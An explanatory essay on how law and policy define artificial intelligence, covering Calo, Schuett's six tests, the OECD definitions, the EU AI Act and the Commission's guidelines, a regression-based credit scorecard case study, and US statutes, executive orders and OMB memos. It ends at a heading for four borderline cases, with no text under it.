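# Defining artificial intelligence for law and policy

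## Why AI is hard to define in law, from Calo to the OECD

In the 1950s, the computer scientist John McCarthy and others gave the name artificial intelligence (AI) to a new field of research that tried to make machines do things that seem to take intelligence. For decades, hardly anyone outside the field had to know exactly what counted as AI. Legislators now do, because a law that regulates, funds or exempts AI has to define it.

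A law's definition of AI can determine who has duties under it. Suppose a statute required anyone selling AI for screening job applicants to test it for bias, and a firm sold software that ranks applicants by adding up points for degrees and years of experience. The firm would have to test the software, or risk a fine, only if it counted as AI. If a grant scheme used the same term, the firm would want its software to count, and if an exemption used it, the firm might change its marketing to qualify. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) calls the question of what a law regulates its material scope, and he separates the sentence that applies the law to AI from the one that defines AI. He argues that legislators should write the first only if they can write the second well.

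### A set of techniques

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a primer for policymakers and other newcomers, the American law professor Ryan Calo (2017) wrote that AI has no "straightforward, consensus definition". He suggested thinking of it as a set of techniques for "approximating some aspect of human or animal cognition using machines". On this view, AI is an umbrella term for techniques that work in quite different ways.

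In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which Calo calls symbolic systems, people write down facts and rules, and the program draws conclusions from them. An email filter might have a rule that sends any message from an unknown sender containing the word "lottery" to the junk folder. In machine learning, a system improves at a task, or builds a model, from data. The programmer gives the filter thousands of messages that users have already sorted, and a training procedure adjusts a numerical weight for each word until the filter mostly sorts as the users did, without anyone writing a rule about lotteries. The resulting set of weights is a simple AI model, the component that turns an input (a message) into an output (junk or not). The AI system is the whole working filter, including its connection to the mailbox.

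The two families overlap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, points out in its guide *What is AI?* that some machine learning produces symbolic rules. Decision-tree learning, for example, turns data into a branching set of conditions that a person could have written by hand. Hand-built programs can also be capable. Engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game so that it could play legally, but it found its strong moves mainly by working through how the game might continue.

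Calo recounts that early researchers expected the most from the symbolic approach, but it yielded few practical applications, and research funding dwindled in the late 1980s. Attention moved to methods that work on real-world data. Machine learning eventually took off because computers became much faster and data much more plentiful, though nearly all of its techniques were already decades old.

People disagree about how complex a system must be to count as AI. Calo reports that some include spam filters that use machine learning and simple social media chatbots, while others reserve the term for something as complex as the guidance software of a fully driverless car. Phone autocorrect could fall on either side. Calo assumes no minimum threshold of complexity in his primer and instead examines how contemporary AI differs from earlier technologies such as computers and the internet.

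The following January, the Little Hoover Commission, a California state body that reviews how government works, asked Ryan Calo why AI was so hard to define clearly. His reply, *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo* (Calo, 2018), gave two main reasons: practitioners disagree about what belongs to AI, and the public misunderstands the technology. The lack of a clear definition need not hinder research, since researchers can work on whichever part of AI they like, but it does hinder policy because the people making it cannot agree on what they are regulating.

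Calo described his primer as "a roadmap, not the road itself", and his definition works well for that purpose, since nobody is fined if it happens to cover autocorrect. The same words would quickly cause problems in a statute. A legal duty must apply to something an inspector can identify, but firms sell products rather than sets of techniques, and a product usually mixes some of those techniques with a great deal of ordinary code. The statute would also need to define "cognition". Otherwise it could cover pocket calculators, since mental arithmetic is surely an aspect of human cognition.

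The techniques that people call AI also change, partly because people stop counting the ones that succeed. The OECD's example is optical character recognition, the software that turns a picture of a page into text. It was once a standard case of AI and still uses textbook AI methods, but the general public no longer thinks of it as AI. Schuett quotes McCarthy's remark that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". A statute that relied on ordinary usage would therefore stop covering techniques as they succeeded.

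### Six tests for a legal definition

Schuett derived six tests for a legal definition from EU and US law. The definition must not be over-inclusive, covering things the law has no reason to regulate, because the EU treaties forbid the Union to go further than its objectives require. It must not be under-inclusive, missing things the law should cover, because a regulation ought to achieve its purpose. It must also be precise and understandable, which follows in the EU from the principle of legal certainty and in the US from the rule that a statute violates due process if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning. The last two tests, practicability and flexibility, have a weaker basis because they are matters of good legislative practice. A court should be able to apply the definition with little effort, and the definition should still work as technology advances.

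Many official definitions of AI are so over-inclusive that they cover a program that converts cups to litres. The program takes in one fact, applies a tiny model of the world (0.24 litres to the cup) and outputs another fact, which is all these definitions require. The example comes from Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reviews one hundred laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two of the documents had no definition, and a quarter of the jurisdictions used one broad enough to include a dollar-store calculator.

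Definitions that require success tend to be under-inclusive. If AI means software that achieves its goals, the definition excludes driving software that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, as Schuett observes. A safety regulator would want to cover that software above all. Definitions based on resemblance to people can include both too much and too little. They cover ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot whose whole script fitted on a page and a half, because it fooled some users into thinking it intelligent, but they exclude powerful programs whose abilities look nothing like ours.

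Definitions of AI are often imprecise because of the word "system". Weitzel found the word in 48 of his documents, but none of them defined it. He imagines an app that hires outdoor workers and uses a separate weather app to estimate how many it needs. It is unclear whether the weather app is part of the hiring system and so carries the same legal duties. Definitions are also harder to understand when a term means one thing to engineers and another to everyone else. A shopkeeper whose website recommends products would probably deny that it "infers" anything, since in everyday English inferring involves reasoning, but an engineer would say that it performs inference every time a page loads.

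In the Turing test, a person chats with a machine and with another human and tries to tell which is which. It would be an impracticable legal definition because a judge would have to run the test for each customer-service chatbot that came before the court. A 1980s statute that covered only hand-written rules would be too inflexible to cover today's spam filters.

Schuett finds the definitions he surveyed highly over-inclusive and vague, and some of them under-inclusive as well. He calls their understandability and practicability debatable, and flexibility is the only criterion they clearly meet. He admits that the grading is subjective, but the pattern makes sense, since wording general enough to last for decades also covers the cups-to-litres converter. He concludes that legislators should stop using the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a law.

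### What researchers and policy documents mean by AI

Part of the vagueness may come from borrowing the wrong kind of definition. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) compared how AI researchers and policy documents define the term. They sorted definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which classifies them by whether they concern thinking or behaving, and by whether the standard is a human being or an ideal of rationality. For example, "doing what would take a person intelligence" uses the human standard, while "choosing actions that achieve a specified goal" uses the rational one.

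They ran two surveys in May and July 2019, recruiting through AI mailing lists and university departments, and analysed answers from 98 researchers in the first and 86 in the second. The first invited respondents to write their own definition of AI. Eighteen did, and 72% of those definitions were of the ideal type. In the second, 65% chose an ideal definition as the best of four samples, and 66% picked an ideal category as the most important for characterising AI. To study policy definitions, they took 40 English-language documents with AI in the title from an inventory of ethics guidelines. Of the definitions in these documents, 57% compared machines with humans. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The word "human" appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of the policy ones, a cruder measure that gave a similar result.

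The 72% figure is based on eighteen people, so the second survey is stronger evidence. "Policymakers" is also a loose label for the other side of the comparison, since the documents came from companies and campaigning organisations as well as governments, and they were guidance, mostly far from being statute. Still, the difference is large, and the team checked its recruitment by repeating the survey with 108 researchers reached through social media and 44 reached through its own contacts.

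The difference also affects which products a law would cover. The first survey asked whether six technologies were based on AI. Of the researchers, 93% agreed at least somewhat that the voice assistant Siri was, 80% that automated licence-plate readers were, and 74% that software matching faces against police booking photos was. None agreed that binoculars were. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, really divided them, with 60% agreeing. Earlier work by members of the same team had found that city government employees did not regard licence-plate readers or photo matching as AI. Officials who had a human-like machine in mind could easily leave both out of a law on AI, although police already used them. Krafft and colleagues therefore recommended a definition that describes function, and chose the OECD's.

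### The OECD's two texts

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which member countries adopted on 22 May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It defines an "AI system" rather than AI because the drafters considered a system more tangible. This addresses one weakness of Calo's wording, since an inspector can point to a system, although it may be unclear where the system ends. The OECD revised the text on 8 November 2023, and the revised version is still in force.

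| Element | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "a machine-based system" | unchanged |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
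| Variation | "varying levels of autonomy" | levels of "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because it no longer fitted the technology. Its note on the changes gives the example of a driving system that follows traffic rules. The rules serve to protect lives, but that aim is not written into the program. A large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that the chatbot was not an AI system because no human had defined those objectives.

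Weitzel thinks the repair fails. The old phrase excluded rogue systems, which pursue goals that nobody gave them, and he thinks the new one does too, because an implicit objective is one that an explicit objective implies. The OECD's explanation, however, counts as implicit those objectives that a system absorbs from training data, including some that its engineers may not know about, which would keep rogue systems inside the definition. But the explanation is not part of the definition, and a court that looked only at the definition's wording might agree with Weitzel. Krafft and colleagues had liked the 2019 text precisely because it made clear that the goals were human ones. The revised definition leaves this out, though the OECD maintains in its commentary that a system's objectives always trace back to a person who started its development.

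"Infers" concerns the role of input. In the OECD's vocabulary, a program that recognises objects in photographs infers how to generate an output when it passes the pixels through its model and computes a label. After the revision, the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum in March of that year that also applies the phrase to building the system, when a model is first derived from data or other input. Human-written rules count as input too, so logic- and knowledge-based systems remain covered. This reading does not clearly exclude the cups-to-litres converter, whose one rule came from a person and whose output follows from its input.

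The new word "content" makes it clear that the definition covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video. It doesn't widen the definition, because the OECD regards content as a subset of the outputs already listed. "Physical" replaced "real" because virtual environments are also real for a system acting in them.

Adaptiveness refers to systems that keep changing once in use, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice. This matters to regulators because a safety check done at release may no longer hold after the system changes. But adaptiveness does little to determine what counts as AI. In the OECD definition, AI systems merely "vary" in autonomy and adaptiveness, so a system that never changes after release still qualifies.

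The OECD revised its definition in 2023 partly to match the rules then under discussion in the EU and Japan. The EU's AI Act adopted most of the 2023 wording, while a US federal statute still has the 2019 version. Weitzel writes that Australia, Chile and Peru also drew on the 2019 text, and the Council of Europe on the 2023 one. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, trace most regulatory and standards definitions back to the OECD. OECD staff continue to build on the 2023 definition in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which maps the features of AI agents onto the definition's elements.

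The copied definition now serves a purpose the OECD did not write it for. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and it defines its terms only for its own purposes. It asks governments and companies to follow broad principles, and a broad definition does little harm there, as in Calo's primer. The OECD's position on a threshold is also close to Calo's. The OECD sees no clear line between AI and other software, only a continuum, and it intends the definition to cover simple systems as well as complex ones. Its commentary accepts that some techniques and settings, such as decisions about public benefits, raise more concern than others, and that anyone applying the definition in practice may need additional criteria to narrow it.

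## What counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turned most of the OECD's wording into binding law. Its main duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their purpose or the kind of product they belong to. Recruitment is one of the listed uses, but the firm whose software ranks job applicants by adding up points would have those duties only if the software also met the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1).

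When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, it listed the techniques that counted as AI in an annex. The list included machine learning but also general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. Critics complained that it would cover many conventional programs, and others doubted that anyone could update it fast enough. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the annex in its 2022 compromise draft and added two recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties. The recitals covered machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and they listed logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as a machine learning technique. The final Article 3(1) names no technique. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability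 to Infer?*, recounts this history because it left open whether a simple regression model is AI.

### The seven elements

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements. The European Commission released a first version of the guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. It promised in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) to update them as new questions arose, and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

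| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | any hardware and software that computes, even quantum or biological | no software |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | some independence from human involvement | tools that a person operates by hand throughout |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | optional | nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | goals that developers encode, or that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour | almost nothing |
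| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | derives outputs through AI techniques | software that only follows fixed human rules, and perhaps simple statistics |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | four broad categories, some of which other software also produces | very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | includes digital spaces and data flows | very little |

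The autonomy test is weaker than it sounds because, on the Commission's reading, a program can pass by producing a result by itself after someone types in figures. Most office software works that way. The Commission adds that no human may have "explicitly and exactly specified" the output. Poretschkin sees two possible readings of this phrase. If it excludes programs that follow human-written rules, the autonomy test is nearly the same as the inference test. If it doesn't, autonomy just means automation and cannot distinguish AI from anything else.

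If the Act required adaptiveness, it would miss much of what banks already call AI. Banking supervisors held workshops with 13 European banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment.

The definition also covers AI agents, which are systems that plan a task, use other software and carry out several steps with little supervision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act never defines "agent", but that an agent meets every element of Article 3(1). An agent meets the autonomy element whether or not it asks for approval before each action. Building up a memory is a form of adaptiveness, and an agent that sends an email or changes a database influences its environment.

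An agent's boundaries are harder to define because it may work through a dozen other programs. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) propose treating several linked AI systems, including agents, as one when together they serve a high-risk purpose and materially influence a decision about an individual. This partly answers Weitzel's puzzle about the hiring app that consults a weather app. The weather app affects how many workers the firm hires but not which ones, so it would probably remain a separate system.

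### The capability to infer

Whether software counts as an AI system depends almost entirely on inference, because the other six elements exclude so little. Recital 12 of the Act calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems. Like the OECD's memorandum, the recital uses inference to mean both obtaining outputs, mainly while a system is in use, and deriving models or algorithms from data, mainly while someone is building it. The Commission reads Article 3(1) as referring to the building phase, so an inspector has to find out how the software was built.

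If a manager at the recruitment firm decided that a degree was worth five points and a year of experience two, the software would fall outside the Act, because recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The same words exclude the cups-to-litres converter, which the OECD's text did not clearly exclude. If a program instead worked out the value of a degree from the records of past employees, the software might be an AI system, although applicants would see no difference.

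Logic- and knowledge-based approaches complicate this, because people write those rules too. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. Doctors supplied the rules, but the program combined them to draw conclusions about patients the doctors had never seen. Any payroll program also applies human rules to people its programmers never met, so it would pass this seemingly reasonable test too. The Commission later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to recognise one.

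### The Commission's four exclusions

The guidelines describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition. Basic data processing, the clearest of the four, includes a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard that charts sales by region. These programs follow fixed instructions, without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage.

The Commission also excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation. Its examples include a weather model that uses machine learning to speed up its cloud physics, and a satellite network that uses it to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The satellite example is odd because elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission classifies a system that uses machine learning to forecast energy consumption as AI, and both systems predict demand on a network. The Commission excludes the satellite network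 on the grounds that its machine learning only makes an established method run better.

Linear and logistic regression appear in the same group, in paragraph 42. The Commission accepts there that "those models have the capacity to infer", but holds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, "the capacity of an AI system to infer transcends basic data processing", so if regression models infer, they should go beyond it too. The Commission could reply that the recital concerns only the inference that AI systems perform, and that lesser kinds exist. But then inference could not serve its purpose in the recital, which is to separate AI from other software. Paragraph 42 also conflicts with the Commission's own account of basic data processing, since fitting a regression to data is surely a kind of modelling.

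Paragraph 42 may not exclude regression models. Read literally, it excludes systems that accelerate or approximate "well established optimisation methods", and it gives regression as an example of such a method. Poretschkin objects that regression is a model rather than an optimisation method. A computer uses optimisation to find the numbers that make the model fit the data best, as it does for every other machine learning model. If this use of optimisation put regression outside the Act, it would also exclude neural networks.

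Classical heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly, are a third excluded group. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax. Such a program looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote. The Commission excludes it because it can assess positions without learning from data. But the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make software AI, and those techniques do not learn from data either. Minimax is a standard search method, and Deep Blue relied on a version of it, so a lawyer could use the guidelines to argue either side of whether Deep Blue was an AI system.

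The fourth group, simple prediction systems, includes a program that uses last week's average temperature as its forecast for tomorrow. Few people would want to regulate such a program, but the Commission's wording excludes all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. A neural network that predicted no better than an average would therefore be excluded because it performed badly. Schuett found the same flaw in definitions that require success.

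The Commission also suggests that long, established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing and so falls outside the definition, but it does not say how many years are enough. Calo observed that nearly all machine learning techniques are already decades old, and the Commission's own example of supervised learning, the spam filter, has also been in use for a long time. Read broadly, the criterion would exclude techniques from the legal definition of AI once they were well established, much like McCarthy's joke that nobody calls a technique AI once it works.

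The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and asks for a case-by-case assessment. This makes it hard for companies to plan, though it may be a sensible approach for a regulator. The law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* that businesses did not get the legal certainty they had hoped for.

### Two credit scorecards

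Credit scoring shows why the inconsistencies matter. The Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but many lenders use logistic regression for this. Poretschkin and his co-author Tabea Naeven, of Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS research institute, proposed a scale that grades systems by how far data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs. The scale covers only these data-driven systems, not logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

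| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing, since people specify everything in advance | hand-written rules |
| 1 | the numbers in a formula that people chose | linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | which of several predefined options to use | automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | the structure of the model, either as explicit rules (3a) or implicitly (3b) | decision trees (3a), nearest-neighbour methods (3b) |
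| 4 | the features in which the model represents its input | deep neural networks, large language models |

The scale was tried out on two scorecards built from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, which lists ten facts about each borrower and whether they fell seriously behind on payments. Age and number of dependents were left out for ethical reasons. The scorecards were trained on 70% of the records and tested on the rest.

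Both scorecards sort each fact about a borrower into bands, such as ranges of monthly income, and give each band a "weight of evidence". This is the natural logarithm of the share of good payers in the band divided by the share of defaulters in it. Borrowers with no recent payment 30 to 59 days late, for example, have a weight of 0.532, so they are about 1.7 times as common among good payers as among defaulters. Logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The data determine the coefficients but not the formula. A last step converts the result into points, where each additional 20 points means the odds of repayment are twice as high.

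The two scorecards differ in who chose the bands. For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision tree searched for the cut-offs that best separated defaulters from good payers, within limits the researchers had set, such as a minimum of 5% of borrowers in each band. A program then added variables one at a time, as long as each improved the predictions enough. For the manual scorecard, the researchers studied tables of default rates, set the cut-offs themselves, and kept every variable that passed a fixed threshold of usefulness. The tree divided known incomes into eight bands with boundaries such as 3,332.5, whereas the researchers chose five bands with round-number boundaries.

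The scorecards were almost equally accurate. The semi-automated one had an AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer, of 0.8517, and the manual one had 0.8502. Their average precision, a measure better suited to rare events such as default, was 0.3737 and 0.3602 respectively. A borrower with two or more recent late payments loses 28 points on the semi-automated scorecard and 29 on the manual one.

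The two scorecards, however, are far apart on the scale. Poretschkin and Naeven grade a whole system by its highest-level component, so the tree puts the semi-automated scorecard at level 3a, where they are confident that the capability to infer exists. The manual scorecard is at level 1, because the data determined only the coefficients. If paragraph 42 means that regression models are not AI, the manual scorecard falls outside the Act. Its purpose would not change that, because a system must meet Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk, as the European Commission confirms in the May 2026 draft.

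This would be awkward to enforce. For late payments of 30 to 59 days, the tree and the researchers chose the same bands, so an inspector could not tell from that part of the finished scorecards which bands came from the tree. The inspector would need records of how the lender built the scorecards. A lender could also move the semi-automated scorecard down to level 1 by setting its own cut-offs and choosing the variables by hand. Poretschkin and Naeven think merging two similar bands would not be enough, because the tree's structure would survive.

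### Does regression count?

There is a good case that the manual scorecard is an AI system. Its coefficients came from data, so someone did "derive" a model from data, as recital 12 puts it. Poretschkin accepts that the guidelines leave room for this reading, which would place the threshold at level 1. The Act's definition of training data also gives it some support, since it refers to training an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters", as happens in a regression, though the definition assumes that the thing being trained is an AI system. The Council's 2022 draft supports this reading too because it mentioned logistic regression, though one could argue that the legislators dropped the mention for a reason. On the wording alone, the broader reading seems better. The narrower reading depends mostly on one confusing paragraph in a non-binding document.

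Financial regulators have not settled whether regression counts as an AI system under the Act. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, lists regression analysis among the AI methods that most EU banks use in its *Special topic* on artificial intelligence, which draws on a spring 2024 survey. The list describes banking practice and does not interpret the Act. In November 2025, Singh and colleagues, who work for the European Central Bank and two national central banks, wrote that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counted.

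The following March, the European Central Bank (2026) asked for linear and logistic regression in credit scoring to be expressly exempted from the high-risk category, a narrower request than declaring that they are not AI. It argued that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how these models work, so they lack the "black-box" character that the Act's stricter rules address. It also argued that banks have long used them under close supervision, and that further rules would add costs without reducing risk much. The exemption would not cover models that form part of a more complex AI system, so the semi-automated scorecard, with its decision tree, might not qualify. The Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL went further and asked for regression to be removed from the definition of an AI system.

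The ECB's argument is stronger on opacity than on discrimination. The Commission says credit scoring is listed partly because a score could unfairly shut people out of loans, housing or electricity. A transparent scorecard makes such unfairness easier to find, but it can still penalise applicants for where they live. The Commission's May 2026 draft discusses credit scoring at length. It covers fraud detection, company loans and margin trading, but not regression, so it leaves the ECB's argument unanswered.

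### A broad definition with few duties

The European Commission responds to complaints about the definition's breadth by saying that the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. According to its guidelines on the definition, the Act regulates systems only if they are used for prohibited practices, are high-risk or belong to a few types subject to transparency requirements. The maker of a trained spam filter, for example, supplies an AI system but normally has no duties under the Act. On this view, a somewhat over-inclusive definition does little harm, because the Act's lists of uses narrow which systems are regulated.

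That defence is fair for spam filters but not for credit scoring or recruitment, which are already on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the definition alone decides whether the duties apply. The Act exempts some systems with listed uses, such as those that perform only narrow procedural tasks, but never systems that profile people, such as credit scoring systems. Reading the definition too narrowly matters more in these cases because it could release a lender from all the high-risk duties.

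The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the Act's lists but not its definition of an AI system. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 3(1). The regulation did amend the definition of "safety component", which helps determine when AI inside a product such as a machine is high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its maker intends it to avert or reduce dangers to people or property. According to the European Parliament, the aim was to make the concept more targeted.

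The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lenders with manual scorecards have until 2 December 2027 to decide whether to rely on paragraph 42.

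## How US statutes and executive orders define AI

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act, but Congress has enacted two quite different definitions of AI. It wrote the first for the military in 2018 and the second for a research programme that became law on 1 January 2021. Each definition applies only to its own part of federal law, though presidents, agencies and the drafters of new bills often adopt one of them by cross-reference.

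### Two definitions in federal statute

Section 238 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 put a senior official in charge of coordinating the Defense Department's work on AI. Under subsection (g), "artificial intelligence" includes five alternatives, or limbs:

1. a system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that can learn from experience and do better when given data
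2. a system that handles tasks calling for "human-like" abilities, which range from perception and planning to communication and physical action
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", a limb that expressly takes in neural networks
4. a "set of techniques, including machine learning", meant to "approximate a cognitive task"
5. a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals

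The fourth limb is close to Calo's "set of techniques". The second and third rest on likeness to humans and the fifth on rationality, so Congress included both sides of the split that Krafft and colleagues later found between policy documents and researchers. This keeps the definition from being under-inclusive, since a powerful program that resembles no human mind can still qualify under the first or fifth limb. But a system needs to satisfy only one limb, so the definition is as broad as all five combined. The word "includes" may make it broader still, because it leaves room for AI that fits none of the five.

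Mark Dalton of R Street, a Washington think tank, reviews the definition in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. He sees advantages for a department that plans decades ahead, since new techniques will probably fit at least one part of the definition. But he thinks the fourth part could cover basic statistical models and rule-based software, and he notes that the first part gives no measure of "significant" oversight. He also worries about "AI washing", or labeling ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. Courts have done little to settle such questions.

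Much of the wording in section 238(g) came from an earlier bill. *America's First AI Legislation* describes that bill, which already contained the phrases "varying and unpredictable circumstances" and "human-like perception". The bill also had a sliding scale, under which a system that performed its tasks in a more human-like way counted as using more AI. Congress dropped the scale in section 238(g), perhaps sensibly, since a legal duty usually either applies or doesn't. Congress may also have meant the section's definition to be temporary, because section 238 directed the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

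The second definition is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which supports research grants, AI institutes, education and coordination between agencies. It is codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2022). The definition's first sentence follows the OECD's 2019 wording in defining AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". A second sentence describes how such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models to formulate options.

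The scope of 9401(3) depends on whether its second sentence is a test or just a description. If a court treated it as a test, software without an automatically built model would fail, and the definition would be much narrower than section 238(g). The OECD expert group behind the 2019 wording had said that people could also build the model manually, but Congress kept only the automated method. If the sentence is just a description, any program that makes a "decision" for a human purpose might qualify, including one that flags unpaid invoices.

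The Mercatus Center's *What Is AI?* (2024), a guide for policymakers, presents 9401(3) as the legal definition of AI. This overstates its reach, since the definition applies only to "this chapter", just as the one in section 238(g) applies only to "this section". Some drafters have used both definitions. One Senate bill from 2023–24 gave AI the meaning in 9401 and then added all five parts of section 238(g), which removed any narrowing effect the newer definition might have had.

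### What the executive orders borrowed

The White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 13859, 2019) used its own definition of AI, "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by a list that ran from core techniques to data sets and standards. The definition is circular, but the order was about budgets. It required research agencies to treat AI as a priority, identify the programmes the priority applied to and estimate their spending on each. An agency that interpreted AI broadly would report higher spending, but this would create no obligations for companies.

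Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), used section 238(g) "as a reference point" for its definition of AI and left the Office of Management and Budget to add further definitions as needed. It required agencies outside defence and intelligence to list their uses of AI every year, publish the lists where the law allowed, and fix or retire any application that conflicted with the order.

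To keep the lists manageable, the order excluded research, national security systems and AI inside common commercial products "such as word processors or map navigation systems". In 2020 the AI in a word processor mostly corrected spelling and grammar, but a word processor can now contain a chatbot that drafts a whole decision letter. The exclusion for common commercial products, which was meant for trivial uses, may therefore cover some serious ones.

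President Biden's order 14110, of October 2023, switched to the definition in 9401(3) and added definitions of AI models, AI systems and several narrower categories. The order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, classes it as applying mainly to government. The order's best-known duty on private companies, to report on very large models, depended on a compute threshold rather than the general definition of AI.

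President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. Three days later he signed order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also used the definition in 9401(3), although the two presidents disagreed about much of AI policy. In the new order, the definition applied to a review of the policies made under Biden's order and to a new national action plan.

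Order 14319, issued in July 2025, used a narrower definition because it dealt with the political slant of chatbots. It barred agencies from buying large language models that did not meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It defined a large language model as a generative AI model trained on vast and diverse data so that it can answer prompts in natural language. The order therefore did not cover a credit-scoring model sold to an agency, whichever general definition of AI applied.

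The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), prioritizes defending government computers against attack. One of its first instructions concerns "National Security Systems", a category defined in an older statute. That instruction's scope therefore depends on which computers need protecting, and officials can carry it out without deciding what counts as AI.

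### Rule-based automation in federal agencies

OMB's current rules for agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo uses the definition of AI in section 238(g), although it helps carry out order 14179, which uses the definition in section 9401(3). This is probably because the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue the memo, also relies on section 238(g).

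In notes on how agencies should read the definition, OMB excludes "robotic process automation", meaning software that does routine office tasks such as copying data between forms, and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly, which would cover a macro recorder that replays a clerk's keystrokes. The exclusion for human-defined rules predates the current administration. HIMSS's *OMB Memo on Federal Agency use of AI* (2024), a summary by a health technology association, lists it in the memo that M-25-21 replaced.

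Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to reject every application from a household whose income is above a fixed limit. The memo does not cover this program, because people wrote its only rule. If the agency instead trains a model on past cases to pick out likely fraud, the model is AI. It is presumed to be "high-impact AI" if it serves as a principal basis for the agency's decisions. The agency must then test it before use, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Under the memo, as under the EU's Act, where the rules come from matters more than what the applicant experiences.

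OMB is stricter than the European Commission about simple models. Under its memo, no system is "too simple to qualify" because of its small number of parameters, its model type or the small amount of data it learned from. The European Central Bank argued for special treatment of regression because it relies on a small and stable set of parameters, but that argument would not exempt a federal agency from the memo. An official may waive particular safeguards only after a written risk assessment finds that they would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

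The memo also handles system boundaries rather well. Its requirements apply only to the functions of an information system that use or rely on AI. An agency that adds a trained fraud detector to an old payments system must assess the detector's work but need not treat the whole payments system as AI.

### Four borderline cases

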